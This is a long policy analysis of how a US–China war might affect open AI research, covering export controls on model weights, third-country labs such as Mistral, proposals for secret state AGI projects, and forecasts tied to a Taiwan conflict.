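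The difference is less clear for papers, because researchers can't post a method online for Chinese readers only. The draft exempts papers that have already been published. A paper that would be the first to disclose a covered model's training method is a harder case, because that method is restricted technology. The ministry's examples of exports that qualify for automatic licences include open-source releases and joint research using foreign resources, but not new papers. Officials could read "open source" broadly enough to include new papers. If they didn't, the export rule would also stop Chinese researchers from learning the method through open publication.

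The American rule of 2025 was clearer on this point, covering the weights of closed models but not published research. Both governments have tried to control finished models and privately held technology while exempting what researchers have already made public. Peacetime policy is therefore better evidence that governments would freeze releases in a war than that they would classify research.

### What a war would change

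Peacetime controls are a fairly good guide to which tools a government would use first in a war. China imposed its registration requirement on the day it announced it, and two leading companies complied within a week. If most developers register, the commerce ministry will have a list of the largest models leaving the country and who is sending them. The United States government got two models taken off the market by sending a letter to one company. Both governments could probably act against a handful of known developers within days, and the legal limits on American power would matter mainly to developers willing to go to court.

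Peacetime controls are a worse guide to how strict wartime rules would be. Companies helped shape the Chinese draft, and American chip sellers campaigned against the 2025 rule. In a war, officials would have less patience with such objections, and foreign sales would matter less if sanctions had already ended many of them.

Much also depends on why Beijing wants the controls. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a commerce ministry spokesperson stressed the danger of criminals and other non-state groups obtaining AI tools that write malicious code. A war would increase that danger only somewhat. But Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as "strategic assets". A government with that view has much more reason to withhold its models from an enemy.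 The size and ranking tests suggest that this is at least part of the motive, because they cover large or successful models even if those models have no special ability to carry out cyberattacks.

China's reasons for openness could also survive a war. On 17 July, the day after Kimi K3 came out, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", though he warned of AI's risks in the same speech. Open weights have won Chinese companies users around the world, and Beijing might want to keep those users in countries that stayed out of the fighting. It could publish older or smaller models and withhold the best ones, much as Alibaba now plans to do with Qwen4. Outsiders would still get new models from China, but these would be further behind the frontier than Kimi K3 was in July.

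## Policy comparison: would labs in other countries keep publishing?

If the United States and China both stopped releasing models and closed their research, labs in third countries would be the only source of new open work. One capable lab might be enough to undermine the secrecy, as in 1939, when Joliot-Curie's lab published its fission results and ended Szilard's attempt to get physicists to withhold theirs. Whether such a lab kept publishing would depend partly on how closely its country was tied to the United States.

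Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and most EU members are US allies and would probably join an American war or its sanctions. The Gulf states, Singapore and India might stay out, but they buy their advanced chips and much of their cloud computing from American companies. Switzerland belongs to no alliance, but its public supercomputer also runs on Nvidia chips.

### What allied labs release

Mistral Large 4 is probably the strongest open-weight model from any third country. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral previewed it through an API on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights for 27 October. The weights came slightly late, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported their release on 29 October. Until then, Mistral advertised the model as open while its documentation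 still listed both the weights and the licence as "coming soon", according to *Mistral Large 4* (2026) by Le Recul, a French site that checks AI companies' claims.

On coding, Mistral's Large 4 is about level with the best Chinese open-weight models. Mistral reports that it scored 19.7% on a private test of whether a project would accept the model's code, against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In blind comparisons, graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%. In defensive security, Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 at 51%, behind models from DeepSeek at 57% and Xiaomi at 56%, although Mistral claims to lead open-weight models.

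South Korea has gone furthest in making openness official policy. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models with state-funded chips, asked them to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, and expected them to release the results for others to use. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because it judged Naver's model, which used part of Alibaba's Qwen to read images, not independent enough. LG, another of the five, has released the weights of a model with 236 billion parameters.

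Canada's main developer, Cohere, published the weights of its 111-billion-parameter Command A in 2025 under a licence that forbids commercial use. Britain's best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to Google, an American company, which would decide whether the lab kept releasing open-weight models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea as countries training models from scratch and aiming to reach the frontier.

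### What other third countries release

The United Arab Emirates has published its Falcon models since 2023. In 2024 an Abu Dhabi government council promised $300 million to a foundation for open models. Singapore publishes SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages. Indian companies mostly build on other people's models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, as Shivam (2026) describes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a coalition, including Mistral and the Indian start-up Sarvam, to pool research, data and computing power for open models.

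Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and it was never close to the frontier. But the Swiss team also published the training code and the means of reconstructing the data, which Mistral and the Chinese labs generally don't release. A researcher who wants to know how to train a model can learn more from Apertus than from a far stronger model released only as weights.

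Many of these projects depend on American or Chinese work:

| Model | Country | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | Trained from scratch on Amazon's cloud |
| K2 Think | United Arab Emirates | Alibaba's Qwen |
| SEA-LION | Singapore | Models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, depending on the version |
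| TAIDE | Taiwan | Meta's Llama |
| Apertus | Switzerland | Trained from scratch on Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer |

A release freeze would first hurt projects that build on someone else's weights. They could keep adapting the last Qwen or Llama for years, but each new version would start from the same ageing model.

### Chips and clouds

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its own systems without another's permission. An American ban would not by itself bind a French or Swiss lab. To enforce it there, Washington would have to restrict access to something the lab needs, most obviously chips.

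American export controls cover some chips made abroad under the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, is covered if its maker used certain American technology or machines, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026 but formally dropped the control on model weights that it had written in January 2025.

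If that control had lasted, its exemption for published weights would have encouraged labs abroad to publish, because the exemption covered weights trained anywhere on American-controlled chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that countries that were not close partners could escape American control by publishing. Those countries included Switzerland, Singapore, India and the Emirates. A wartime government would presumably not repeat the exemption.

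Commerce can also limit what people do with chips after buying them. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China or 21 other listed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. As National Law Review explains, an owner who bought chips for another purpose needs American permission before serving such customers.

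The Commerce Department bureau that wrote the rule says it is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits (BIS, 2026). The rule does not affect a French lab that trains and publishes its own model. But a wartime rule could use the same mechanism to let foreign labs keep buying chips only if they withheld the weights of the models they trained.

The legal basis for such a rule would be shaky. WilmerHale says the November rule already appears to extend Commerce's authority from chips to services that foreign companies provide. A foreign lab might still comply, because suing in an American court would not get it chips for the following year. The November rule already applies this kind of pressure without involving a court, by requiring data centres that already serve the listed companies to get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions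 on future exports.

Washington's hold over chips weakens once they are delivered. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of them, about five times the number in the November limit even if each is no better than an H100. A lab with that many could keep training models of similar size for several years, though its frontier rivals would be buying better chips. Washington could do little to stop it beyond ending repairs and software updates. Some states might turn to Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* traces Ascend's spread. But China would probably need all its own chips in a war, and American officials already warn that using Ascend chips abroad can break US export rules.

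This pressure would be strongest on countries in the middle group. In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a group of countries with easier access to American technology, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE*, so the Emirates now have more to lose by annoying Washington. In November the United States tightened its rules for Singapore. Advanced chips sent there now need a licence unless they go to American-owned companies that meet certain conditions, which pushes local researchers towards renting chips from American firms.

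A country can lose access to rented chips more easily than to chips it owns. Lawfare reports that the Emirates trained a recent Falcon model on about 256 H100s in Amazon's cloud. Amazon could close that account in a day, but a rich state could buy that many chips and keep them at home.

### Websites, allies and the EU's list

Most labs distribute their weights through Hugging Face, an American company that would have to obey US sanctions. Khawam argues that export controls on open weights can work only at the right chokepoints, and a website that nearly everyone uses looks like one. In 2019 GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code, restricted the private projects of users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions, but left public projects open.

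Blocking a site mostly makes models harder to find. Alibaba runs a large site of its own, and Mistral announced its first model in 2023 by posting a link for BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central website. If Large 4 takes up a terabyte, a university with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in a little over two hours from anyone who has it.

Allied governments can block releases by labs in their own countries, and Washington would press them to. The Dutch firm ASML makes the world's most advanced machines for printing chips. Under American pressure, the Netherlands withheld a licence for ASML to ship its best machine to China in 2019, but it did not add older models to its controls until 2023. That took four years in peacetime, even for a close ally with only one company to watch. British and French fission physicists quickly stopped publishing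 in 1939, which suggests that a shared war would shorten the delay a great deal.

The EU has its own list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the Union. Sending software abroad electronically counts as an export, so the list could in principle cover weights, but as of its 2025 update it did not. The list also exempts software and technology "in the public domain", so if the EU added weights to it, they would need a licence only until somebody published them. EU governments mostly update the list to follow international agreements, which takes years, but any member can impose national controls for reasons of public security. France could therefore stop Mistral from publishing weights without waiting for the rest of the EU. A lab in Switzerland, outside the EU, would answer to Swiss law.

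### Why they would go on

Small labs publish because it wins them customers they would not otherwise get. Few companies would choose Mistral's Large 4 over Claude Opus 5.5 on quality alone, but they can run Large 4 on their own machines and change it. Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that tested the model, told Mistral that this helps with clients who must keep their data in a particular country. A freeze on American and Chinese releases would remove most of Mistral's competitors for these customers.

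Governments increasingly want to avoid depending on a single AI supplier, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, found that countries see open weights as the most practical way to do so. Countries saw the risk in June, when a letter from the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide. Saif Khan, a former US official, told Axios in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, cites the shutdown to argue that public services, defence and hospitals cannot depend on access that another country can cut off overnight.

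Within days of the letter, the Chinese lab Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Lawfare says this was no coincidence. Training a model takes longer than a few days, so the order can have affected only the timing and marketing of these models.

China's draft export controls gave other countries another reason to build their own AI models. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (Vivek Chilukuri, October 2026) treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights and considers what that would mean for AI sovereignty. The commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China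 Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Consensus Drift expects tighter supply to push some governments from adapting foreign models to training their own. Any that released the weights would add to the supply of open models.

### Why they would stop

A state can want its AI to be independent without wanting it to be open. A French ministry that runs Large 4 on its own servers is equally independent of Washington whether or not the public can download the model. Sakana can also keep its promise to its customers without publishing anything. A government at war that has paid for a national model has the same reason as Beijing to treat it as a strategic asset.

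The commercial reason for openness could also weaken. Openness now distinguishes Mistral from larger American rivals, but the company has kept some of its models closed before. If the Chinese models were gone, customers who needed models they could run themselves would have few alternatives, so Mistral could sell them the weights under contract and publish nothing. This would hurt universities, which use the same models for free.

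Labs in other countries also draw on methods published abroad. While building Large 4, Mistral's developers could read everything that DeepSeek, Moonshot and American universities published, even if the model itself is European from start to finish, as Mistral says. Nvidia's coalition also gives Mistral and Sarvam a share in American research and computing, which the US government could end with a letter to Nvidia.

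Downloading open weights doesn't end buyers' dependence on the supplier, either. Lawfare compares open weights with the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies sold to Ethiopia twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain any bargaining power over its own network. Free models likewise draw their users towards the supplier's chips, cloud services and later versions.

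These reasons suggest that the three groups would act differently. Allied labs would probably go on publishing ordinary academic work, much as most university physics outside fission stayed open early in the Second World War, but their governments would review or block the release of their strongest models. Gulf and Singaporean labs would adopt whatever publishing policy protected their supply of chips. The Swiss universities have the most freedom but the least capable models. Mistral is the hardest to predict, because it is the most capable of these labs and is based in France, a nuclear-armed NATO country that might decide it did not have to follow the United States into a war in Asia.

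### What the field would still receive

About 30% of affiliations on ICLR 2026 posters were neither Chinese (40%) nor American (30%), which gives a rough idea of how much published research would continue. Nobody has split that 30% by alliance, so the table assumes that American allies supply two thirds of it. For models, the table starts from the best open-weight developer still releasing them.

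| Who stops publishing | Research still published | Best new open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | About 30% | Large 4's successors |
| The United States, China and US allies | About 10% | Small models, such as Apertus's successors |
| The United States and its allies, but not China | About 50% | Chinese models, with about today's lag |

The loss of ideas would be smaller than the loss of papers, because labs often find the same things. In the five-group example, the two groups that kept publishing found 51% of the year's ideas, compared with 83% for all five. But those two groups were as good as the other three, and few third-country labs are that strong.

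Large 4 is probably six to nine months behind the closed frontier. It ties on coding with GLM-5.3, which came out in August and was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and Large 4's weights came out more than two months later. If Mistral kept releasing models but progressed at half the frontier's speed because it lacked new chips and other people's methods, it would fall another six months behind in the first year of a war. Outsiders would then be working with models 12 to 15 months behind. If Mistral stopped releasing too, the lag would grow by a full year instead of six months.

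China's choice affects these figures more than any third country's, because Chinese institutions produce more of the research than all third countries combined and also release most of the best open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review stronger ones and keep the most sensitive at home. If that policy survived a war, third countries might keep getting most of their new models from China, and American allies would have to decide whether to let their companies use them.

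## Forecasts and scenarios: secret state-led AI projects

Few people have tried to forecast what a war would do to open AI research. More people have predicted or proposed a secret state-led AI project, usually because they expect a race between the United States and China. They write mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all of that work).

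### Predictions of locked-down labs

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he imagined the last stage of the work happening in a SCIF, a secured room where American officials handle top-secret information. Companies would still do much of the building, but on the government's terms.

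He wanted the labs to become secretive well before then. According to Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he called for "B-21 bomber-grade" security, a reference to a new American stealth aircraft. This security would protect training methods as well as weights, because he thought stolen methods would give China much of the American lead. He accepted that strict security might slow a lab down, by a tenth in his example, but preferred slightly slower progress if the country could keep its lead. He expected the government project to move very fast.

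Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the forecast. The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 and that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. Such a fund attracts more money if investors expect rapid progress.

AI 2027 (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors, tells a similar story month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI that triples the pace of its research on algorithms, and decides not to release it. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and Chinese spies inside the company. China still steals the weights, and the US government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security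 team. Meanwhile, China starts gathering its best researchers and chips into one collective.

Research speeds up in the scenario as secrecy grows, but the speed-up comes from AI systems doing more and more of the research and from OpenBrain having more chips than anyone else. The authors drew on more than 30 runs of a tabletop exercise, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments. Such exercises are good at finding moves that seem natural to the players, who may share the organisers' assumptions. The authors offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario. The Chinese merger begins in mid-2026 in the scenario, but in December 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were still competing, at least in public. Moonshot had published the weights of its best model a month earlier.

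### Calls for a national programme

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It wanted the government to fund long-term contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give their equipment orders priority. In its recommendation, the commission did not specify which results should be secret or whether the companies' researchers could go on publishing.

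*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a project under the government's direct control. If the president used the Defense Production Act to claim most of the advanced chips for it, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the government banned nothing and nationalised no company.

### Secrecy and the risk of attack

Other writers think a secret race would invite attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres. They compare this threat of sabotage to nuclear deterrence and think it already exists. Hendrycks directs an AI safety research centre, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

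They want developers to guard the weights of the most powerful models, mainly to keep them from terrorists, but they also want rival states to be able to see into one another's data centres. A government that hid its whole project would be going against the second recommendation. They don't estimate how fast a state project would progress, though successful sabotage would slow it.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays commissioned by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so she favours a faster and more transparent race. Miles Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed itself is dangerous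 because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller lists ways to prevent an attack on an AGI project, including hiding the facilities.

Mueller's suggestion is in tension with Kreps's argument. A hidden data centre is harder to hit, but a rival that can't see the work may assume the worst and attack sooner. The editors' summary contains no proposal for a secret state project.

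| Source | What would be secret | Who would run the work | Expected effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Weights and training methods | Government, with companies under contract | Security slows labs a little; the project is very fast |
| AI 2027 | The best models and what they can do | A company under growing government control | Much faster, because AI does the research |
| The commission | Not stated | Companies with government contracts | Faster |
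| Hendrycks and colleagues | Weights of the strongest models | Companies and states | Rivals may sabotage a bid for dominance |
| Kreps, in the RAND collection | As little as possible | Not stated | Favours a faster race |

### How likely is a state-led project?

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports on a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. Participants assumed that somebody in the United States would, by 2035, build an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, and estimated the chance that the government would lead the project. Leading meant deciding when to start and stop training and acquiring the finished model.

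The average answer was 34%, with an average range of uncertainty from 11% to 61%. Experts averaged 40% and forecasters 28%. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led group of labs, at 14%, followed by a contract with a single company, at 9%. If the government did lead the project, they saw a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, the agencies most used to working in secret, would control it.

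The organisers also showed participants figures for 35 earlier American innovations. The government had led 78% of the very large projects on the list but only 23% of the advances in AI, so the record supports a high or a low estimate depending on which group seems most like AGI. Most participants raised their estimates a little after seeing the figures, and their final answers stayed close to their first ones.

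The questions didn't mention war or secrecy. The usual reasons for doubt were that Washington prefers to leave AI to private firms and that it may act too slowly. A war with China would weaken both reasons. Five of the eleven participants said an adversary's progress in AI would make the government more likely to compel a company to do the work. The 34% is therefore best read as a peacetime estimate, and the wartime figure would probably be higher.

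### The dispute over the Manhattan Project

American officials like to compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies mislead AI policy, but finds them useful for showing how much responsibility can rest on individuals. The president alone can order a nuclear launch, and a few company heads can decide to release an AI model that might eventually harm millions. But most of the harm from AI would come later, when other people misuse a released model. She quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to releasing a powerful technology for anyone to use and improve. She also thinks the government needs more time to deal with the dangers, which is hard to reconcile with a crash programme to win the AI race.

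Others object that the government owned and ran the bomb project, whereas companies own AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that private firms hold the main intellectual property and make most of the investment, and that governments have lost the chance to monopolise the technology. A commentary in Mint calls the two efforts "polar opposites" for the same reason. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons had no immediate commercial use, while investors already finance AI on a scale that once required a government.

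The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is an example for these critics. It combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology companies. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the government has gone from owner in the 1940s to "tenant" today. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* makes a similar contrast and notes that the bomb project served a war that Congress had declared.

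That last point would no longer apply in an actual war. Private ownership would still matter, but it is a weaker objection to secrecy than to nationalisation. Private firms such as Du Pont built and ran secret plants for the Manhattan Project, and officials today would have only a few AI companies to watch.

The critics have a stronger case on speed. In notes on a paper in favour of publicly run AI, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood says he would like to see the full argument that government involvement would speed up the industry, since it is already one of the most competitive races that private firms have ever run. The Manhattan Project sped up once it had money and top priority, but AI companies already have a great deal of money. A state project would have to gain its speed mainly by pooling chips and making rival labs share what they now hide from one another. In the five-group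 example, pooling alone more than doubled the ideas that three groups could use, though compartmentalisation took back some of the gain.

Critics also doubt that much is left to hide. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* notes that the AI race relies on known mathematics and model designs, and needs a wider network of firms than the secluded wartime labs did. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay answering Aschenbrenner, argues that most technologies with military uses, such as electricity and computing, stayed largely private. On this view, a government can keep its lead by controlling only the last steps, such as fitting a general model into a weapon.

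A commenter under *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that electricity has nothing like a file of weights that a spy can copy, and that each better training method divides the cost of a model. If one country knew three secret methods that each halved the computing needed, its rival would need eight times as many chips to train the same model. A government would then have good reason to control the methods and the people who know them, as well as the finished weapon. The advantage would shrink as the rival discovered the same methods itself.

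### What a Taiwan war would do to AI timelines

Most discussion of how a war would affect AI concerns Taiwan, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips. The most detailed forecast is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do almost any valuable task at human cost or less, and multiplied the chances of ten conditions they thought it required.

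One of the ten conditions is that no war causes a long delay. They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year at about 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of such a delay, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it. Dropping this condition would raise their final estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.6%, because the other nine make the total small.

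Their 75% estimate is based on the threat to chip supply. They list many ways a Chinese invasion could cut TSMC's supply to AI labs, from bombing and sabotage to a shortage of imported materials, and expect other factories to need years to replace it. They don't discuss classification, conferences or open weights. They also assume that transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would push it past that date. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower the risk estimate substantially. Both say they aren't experts on war, and they relied heavily on other people's forecasts of it.

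A more direct forecast comes from Manifold, a site where people bet play money. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is about whether the boost from military research would outweigh the damage to the chip industry. In December 2025, about 15 people had taken part, and the traders put the chance that war would shorten timelines at 18%. If no war happens, the market pays out to nobody, so traders have little reason to think hard about it. The "boost" might include secret military work, but the question doesn't mention secrecy.

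An even smaller market, Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar*, is only about how much computing chips would provide per dollar ten years after an invasion. It apparently has five traders, and its odds imply a 30% chance that chips would give at most twice as much computing per dollar as before. At roughly the past pace, doubling every two and a half years, computing per dollar would rise sixteenfold in ten years.

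*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online post from 2025 or 2026, comes closest to connecting war with secrecy. Its author, who claims no expertise on China, cites Manifold odds of 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post predicts that a war would "almost certainly" slow AI by disrupting chip supply, but gives no probability or length for the delay. It cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip output might stay at the level of the early 2000s for 15 years. It briefly adds that if leaders came to see AGI as decisive during the war, they might start "secret Manhattan Projects" and attack each other's data centres. It also criticises prominent AI forecasts for omitting the chance of a war that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. Metaculus, a large forecasting site, lists a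 Taiwan war as a "key factor" for one of its questions on general AI, but does not say how large the effect would be.

| Source | Date | People | Probability given | Does it cover secrecy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | June 2023 | 2 | 30% that war delays transformative AGI past 2042 | No |
| *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* | December 2025 | About 15 | 18% that war shortens timelines | Not by name |
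| Manifold, on chip prices | Undated | About 5 | 30% that value for money at most doubles in ten years | No |
| *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | 2025 or 2026 | 1 | None for the effect on AI | One short passage |

Many of the people behind these forecasts and proposals are connected. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Sanders have all worked at OpenAI. RAND commissioned the essays on the AGI race and supplied the facilitator and software for Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop. Open Philanthropy helps to fund the RAND programme and ran the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, because they may be repeating one another's assumptions. Their main predictions are still untested, since the dates run from 2027 to 2042 and the Taiwan forecasts depend on a war that hasn't happened.

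None of these forecasters discusses how a chip shortage would change the value of secrecy. If the chip factories in Taiwan stopped, labs everywhere would be limited to the chips they had, and a method that halved the computation needed for training would be worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Governments would then have more reason to classify such methods and to gather the remaining chips in one project. AI progress might well slow after such a war, and it would be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from secrecy rather than the lost factories.
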